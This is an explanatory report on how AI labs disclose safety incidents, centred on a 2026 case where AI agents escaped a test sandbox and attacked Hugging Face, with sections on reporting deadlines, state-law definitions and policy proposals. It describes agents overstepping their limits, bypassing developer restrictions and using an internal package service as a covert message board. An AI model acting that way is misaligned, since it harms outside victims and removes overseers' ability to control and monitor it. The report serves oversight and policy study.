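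As a partial remedy, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure they have enough money and access. If a law guaranteed access, evaluators would have less to fear from publishing bad news.

Staffing limits even an evaluator with complete freedom. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic's search for its own breaches eventually covered about 481 million transcripts, which gives some idea of the volume. A small team can check whether the company's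 methods are sound, but it can't look for every failure.

### What labs disclose after an incident

#### How the news of the Hugging Face breach came out

The public account of the breach emerged over almost six weeks. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it earlier that week. The company did not know whose agent it was, so other labs learned that such an attack was possible but not which tests or models to worry about.

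OpenAI supplied that information on 21 July. It said GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had been taking a hacking test with their production filters off, in a sandbox meant to have no internet access. Other labs could now look for similar tests of their own. Anthropic began looking on 23 July and disclosed three breaches a week later.

Anthropic had not noticed any of the breaches before then, and a competitor's public statement seems to have prompted it to look. Some labs might have found their breaches anyway, since the contractor Irregular told its customers in late July about a fault in its tests, but Anthropic was already searching by then.

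OpenAI's first statement did not say how the two models worked together or how the company's internal controls had failed, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted a detailed transcript. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no publication date.

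The report appeared on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, and METR published its own investigation the same day. Other labs could now see which warnings OpenAI's staff had missed and check whether their own staff would have missed them. OpenAI had good reasons to take some time, because it was still investigating and describing a flaw before it was fixed could have helped attackers. But a lab with similar weaknesses would have kept operating with them during those 36 days.

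Outsiders have had to find some other incidents themselves. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging* (2026) reports that Transluce traced attempts AI agents made in May and June to hack a Canadian government archive. Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. Transluce did not confidently attribute the agents to OpenAI, although their methods resembled those of agents it had linked to the company.

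#### OpenAI's six- and twelve-day targets

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set itself deadlines for future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the procedure works:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case.
2. The safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks.
3. OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12.
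4. A larger investigation takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve other organisations.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation. It can delay the details for security, to meet legal obligations or to give somebody time to repair a flaw. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

The targets are a clear improvement for smaller incidents. The oldest of the six new cases dated from the previous October, about 11 months before the public heard of it. Major breaches of other companies would probably go on the slow track, for which OpenAI has not set a deadline. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach the day after making the connection, well inside either target, but took more than a month to produce the full report.

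The procedure could matter most for the early signs of a breach. One of the six cases was about models using OpenAI's internal package service as a message board, the same behaviour a team at the company had noticed in late May. If an employee had flagged it on 29 May and it had needed only a minor investigation, a 12-day limit starting then would have expired on 16 June. Other labs would have heard about it more than three weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This assumes an employee would have seen its importance.

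OpenAI's deadlines are voluntary. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common disclosure standard. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

#### Why the law may not have required a report

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This seems surprising, because a model had escaped its sandbox and attacked another company.

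The explanation is probably the legal definition of a "critical safety incident". California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use the same one, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited.

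The fourth category doesn't require harm, but a case has to meet several conditions at once:

- **Deception:** the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents did bypass OpenAI's restrictions, but in July nobody outside could tell whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Not an intended part of a test:** the behaviour did not take place in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a real company, so the breach arguably meets this condition.
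- **Catastrophic risk:** the way the model acted showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because a limited data breach is a long way from mass casualties.

They object that officials often can't judge such questions until they have the report that the law is supposed to give them. This criticism is strong because a developer that is unsure whether its model was deceptive can reasonably decide that it has nothing to report, and the state then never gets the evidence that would settle the question. Even a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

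OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

GovAI wants governments to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its other recommendations would also have made a difference in July:

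- **Tracing agents:** better ways to identify whose agent is responsible could have shortened the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's.
- **Keeping records:** developers would have to preserve specified data. OpenAI wiped its agents' first message board when it rebuilt the package service.
- **Outside investigation:** sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would get an independent investigation. METR's was brief and voluntary.
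- **Repairs and shared lessons:** developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, and somebody would check that they had done so and that other labs had learned from it.

GovAI also suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. This protection could ease the fear of liability that makes labs reluctant to share. But an overly generous safe harbour would let a careless lab escape responsibility by reporting quickly, so a trial makes more sense than a permanent exemption.

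### Which channel tells other labs most, and how soon

| Channel | Speed | Detail | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | No published deadline | Can include working jailbreaks | Six member companies |
| **Joint test of 2025** | About two months from testing to publication | Scores, examples and limitations | The two labs, then everyone |
| **Government institutes** | Can be before release | Full findings for the tested lab; less in public | The tested lab first |
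| **Embedded evaluators** | Weeks or months | High, apart from redactions | Everyone, if the evaluator can publish |
| **OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face** | One day after it made the connection | A basic outline | Everyone |
| **OpenAI's technical report** | 36 days after the first statement | A detailed chronology | Everyone |
| **Mandatory reports** | 72 hours in New York; 24 hours to 15 days in California | Often a date and a short summary | A government agency |

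CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the legal deadlines and notes that the EU's code of practice and California's law both vary the deadline with the severity of the incident. A report filed within 72 hours helps other labs only if the agency shares it. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict what officials can share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI, even with the federal government.

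OpenAI's short statement of 21 July had the most visible effect of any of these disclosures, because Anthropic started looking for its own breaches two days later. The statement gave few technical details, but another lab needed to know only what kind of test had gone wrong and which safeguards had been off. A lab can usually publish that much without revealing a trade secret or teaching anyone an attack, and it doesn't have to finish its investigation first.
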